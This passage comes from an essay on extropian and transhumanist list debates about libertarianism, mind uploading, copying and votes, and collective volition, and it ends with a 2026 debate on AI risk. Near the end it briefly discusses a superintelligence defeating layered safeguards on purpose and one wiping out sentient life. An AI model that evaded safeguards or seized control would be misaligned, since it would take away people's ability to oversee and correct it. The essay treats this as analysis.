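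Part of the quarrel was about manners. Mike Lorrey, a list subscriber, answered Hughes's essay by equating social democracy with bolshevism and joking about re-education camps. Hughes said this was typical of the list. Yudkowsky thought Hughes noticed such messages because they offended him, and argued that an unmoderated list attracts a wider range of opinions than most forums, so it will contain more extreme ones even if the average is moderate. Max More called the bolshevik label entirely inappropriate and said "Menshevik" would have been nearer, though still wrong.

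After reading the replies, Hughes wrote that he now understood vocal libertarians to be a minority on the list. "No, they're not," Yudkowsky answered. More said he did not know the proportions and was not very interested in labels, but he had noticed more people who, like him, often sounded libertarian but were less committed to an ideology and more concerned with results.

A poll of the list that February and March supports Yudkowsky. Hughes reported in his revised essay that 56 per cent of respondents described themselves as libertarians or as anarchists who favoured self-government. Another 15 per cent chose options that mostly meant wanting a minimal state. The poll counted only those who chose to answer, and it does not show who wrote the most messages, but it makes a libertarian minority unlikely. Libertarians were a much smaller share of the World Transhumanist Association. In polls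 of its members that Hughes (2006) passed on to a later extropian list in *Politics of the WTA*, 11 per cent called themselves libertarians in 2003 and 10 per cent in 2005, and a few more chose related labels such as anarcho-capitalist.

On 9 January 2002 a subscriber argued that the Association had adopted the libertarian position on the one question that mattered to transhumanists without admitting it. The Association claimed to take no political side, yet its declaration asserted a moral right to use technology to extend one's abilities. Calling something a moral right means that others, including governments, would be wrong to interfere with it.

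This argument proves less than the subscriber thought. Someone can believe that people have a right to enhance themselves and also that the state should tax the rich to pay for other people's enhancements, a possibility the Association's FAQ had raised. But the subscriber had found a real tension between this right and any attempt to steer evolution. If people have a right to change themselves in any way that harms nobody, they have a right to stop caring about leisure and to outsource their minds piece by piece. No single person who does this harms anyone. Bostrom feared the damage that many such people and their copies would together do to everyone else's prospects, and a right based only on the harm done by individual acts does not account for it.

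Hughes trusted democratic institutions to handle conflicts between humans and posthumans. The Association's answers likewise recommended stable democratic traditions and an international rule of law. However, democracy is also vulnerable to selection if minds can copy themselves. Suppose a thousand people will vote in ten weeks on whether to tax copying, and one of them is an upload who doubles her numbers every week by copying herself. By the time of the vote there are 1,024 of her, and if each copy has a vote, they can defeat the other 999 people. Bostrom's 1998 safeguard, which let human descendants overrule a superintelligence's laws by democratic decision, has the same weakness. A democracy of uploads would have to restrict copying or ration votes before it could control anything else.

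Hughes and Hanson argued about uploads directly a few years later. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), Hughes had called Hanson's forecast of an economy full of cheap, rapidly copied minds a "dismal, elitist utopia" that revived Marx's prediction of universal poverty, this time inside a computer. Hanson answered on the Association's email list on 29 March 2006, and the debate lasted into April. He held that total wealth would rise, so everyone could be better off if people accepted uploads, or at worst taxed them, and did not try to delay or segregate them. A tax was also Bostrom's preferred instrument, but he wanted it to change what selection favoured, while Hanson wanted it to share out the gains.

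Hughes still wants democratic control, but he has become much warier of machines. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes 2026) reconsiders the bioethicist Nicholas Agar's 2010 argument that radically enhanced humans might become a hostile overclass and that society should prevent this. Hughes still rejects that argument about people who enhance themselves gradually under democratic government. But he now thinks it is a strong one against creating completely alien machine minds, and against the "oligarchs" building them. He calls for a strict immigration policy for such minds. His opponents include people who welcome artificial successors to humanity, as Moravec did.

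### Leisure on trial

The discussion turned to selection itself in autumn 2004, when Bostrom told SL4 about his finished paper. Sebastian Hagen, who had said that he might turn himself into a mind that only works, questioned the premise that leisure is worth protecting. He did not understand why the activities on Bostrom's list, such as humour and friendship, were relevant to the value of human life. He wanted to pursue "whatever has objective moral relevance", but he did not know what that was, so his immediate goal was to get more intelligence working on the question. Yudkowsky had told Bostrom much the same in 1998.

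Michael Wilson, a subscriber who hoped to help build a superintelligence, replied on 1 October. He asked what else human life consisted of, as distinct from a program proving theorems on somebody's computer. He also thought it was confused to expect physics to specify what minds should want.

Hagen argued that if nothing has objective moral relevance, then nothing he did would matter, so he could leave that possibility out of his calculations. This argument works only for someone who cares about nothing except objective value. A person who enjoys her friends' company has a reason to keep it whether or not objective values exist, and she would lose something if she gave it up to search for them and found none.

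Hagen also complained that Bostrom's policies could make problem-solving much less efficient, though he admitted that his own plans might bias him. Wilson replied that being less efficient only means things take longer. If people had dealt with the problem of competition, he asked, "what's the hurry?"

That reply depends on there being no competitors elsewhere, a problem Hagen himself addressed. Given the age of the universe, he argued, two civilisations are very unlikely to reach superintelligence at about the same time. The first would have so long to build and do research before they met that some inefficiency might not matter. Wilson took Hagen to have shown that the danger lay in competition within a single civilisation. If so, a singleton at home could keep its musicians even in a galaxy with other inhabitants.

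Wilson also raised a problem that the quarrel over the Sysop had missed. Even if a Sysop stopped minds from doing "nasty things to each other", he wrote, meaningful forms of competition would remain unless minds with subjective experience lived apart from those without it. He said that he and several others working towards the singularity had had their "former libertarian ideals gutted by the realities of posthuman existence". He added that anyone who was still a libertarian about the long term arguably did not understand the issues yet.

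There were no posthumans to observe, so transhumanists could only argue about what might happen. Hagen's plan worried Wilson, among other things. If Hagen gave up subjective experience and then copied himself, the universe might end up full of selfish replicators, and people who had never agreed to this would have to live with the result or be killed by it. Wilson wanted to prevent such a change unless everyone it might affect understood and approved the consequences. This is the opposite of More's rule that nobody may interfere with another person's development. Taken literally, Wilson's condition would give every living person a veto over every risky enhancement, so somebody would have to decide which enhancements were dangerous enough to need everyone's approval.

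Wilson hoped to avoid an actual vote through collective volition, which Yudkowsky had proposed earlier that year. Under that proposal, a superintelligence would work out what people would want if they were more intelligent and better informed, and would be guided by the result. Peter McCluskey asked Wilson whether anyone should be upset if fully informed people would freely choose a path that ended with minds nothing like their own.

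This was the best libertarian question in the exchange. Wilson replied that "fully informed" is a problem when an issue is too complex for someone to understand, because something more intelligent then has to form an opinion for her. Collective volition would use an improved version of the person, but the improvements might remove something she valued. She would be unable to see that it was gone, and the improved version would see no reason to mention it. Wilson thought the superintelligence running the process would have to watch for such losses as a neutral party, and he admitted that this made the whole scheme harder.

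Jeff Albright defended something close to spontaneous order. He thought people could influence the direction of their path but not its destination, because growth is open-ended and nobody can extrapolate or control it. Wilson called this simply wrong. He wrote that nobody knew how far prediction was possible, but that a sufficiently powerful mind could make the future simpler by force, for example by wiping out all sentient life. That is a good reason to fear a superintelligence, but it hardly answers Albright, who could reply that Wilson had shown only an unwanted form of control to be possible.

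### The debate of January 2026

More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky met again online in January 2026, with the artist Natasha Vita-More, who is married to More and had long been active among the extropians. They discussed the future of AI and disagreed about it at least as much as they had on the old list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reported the meeting on 29 January.

In 1998 Yudkowsky told Bostrom that delay made things worse and that the only way to find out whether superintelligences would be moral was to try it. Bostrom was then the more cautious of the two and was thinking of waiting for a year. Yudkowsky now believes that if anyone builds a superintelligence whose inner workings people do not understand, everyone will die, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026). He calls for a global halt, according to the announcement of the debate, *AI and Human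 Change*.

More defends his "proactionary principle", which favours progress guided by informed risk-taking. He argues that excessive caution itself does existential harm. This is close to what Yudkowsky used to say about delay, although More has never shared Yudkowsky's expectation that a single machine would soon decide everything. In 1998 More expected superintelligence to come gradually and to depend on others. Someone who expects this can hope to correct mistakes as they appear.

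Sandberg takes a position between them, accepting that the risks are real but arguing that several layers of defence might make AI approximately safe. If three independent safeguards each miss one failure in ten, only one failure in a thousand gets past all three. The calculation is much less reassuring if the failures have a common cause, and a machine intelligent enough to defeat one safeguard on purpose may be able to defeat the others too.

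Vita-More objects to the metaphors in Yudkowsky's case, such as the machine that turns everything into paperclips. She thinks they assume rigid goals and leave out the feedback and oversight that shape actual systems. In her view, people can keep adapting AI to human purposes as it develops. Her optimism resembles More's trust in experiment, and both depend on early mistakes being small enough to survive.

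Yudkowsky's halt would require central control. Finding and stopping every project in every country, including secret ones, would take something close to a singleton, though one with a single task. This authority would need to know much less than one that steered evolution, because it would have to recognise a dangerous computer project but not judge which posthuman lives were worth living. More's principle leaves such decisions with the many people who take the risks, and Sandberg's layers of defence do not depend on any one authority being infallible.

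None of these four positions, as the announcement and the summaries describe them, involves selection. The catastrophe Yudkowsky expects needs only one machine, so it could happen even if posthumans never competed. A halt or good enough safeguards might prevent it. But if people later built superintelligence safely and began to upload themselves, they would still have to decide how freely they could make copies of themselves.
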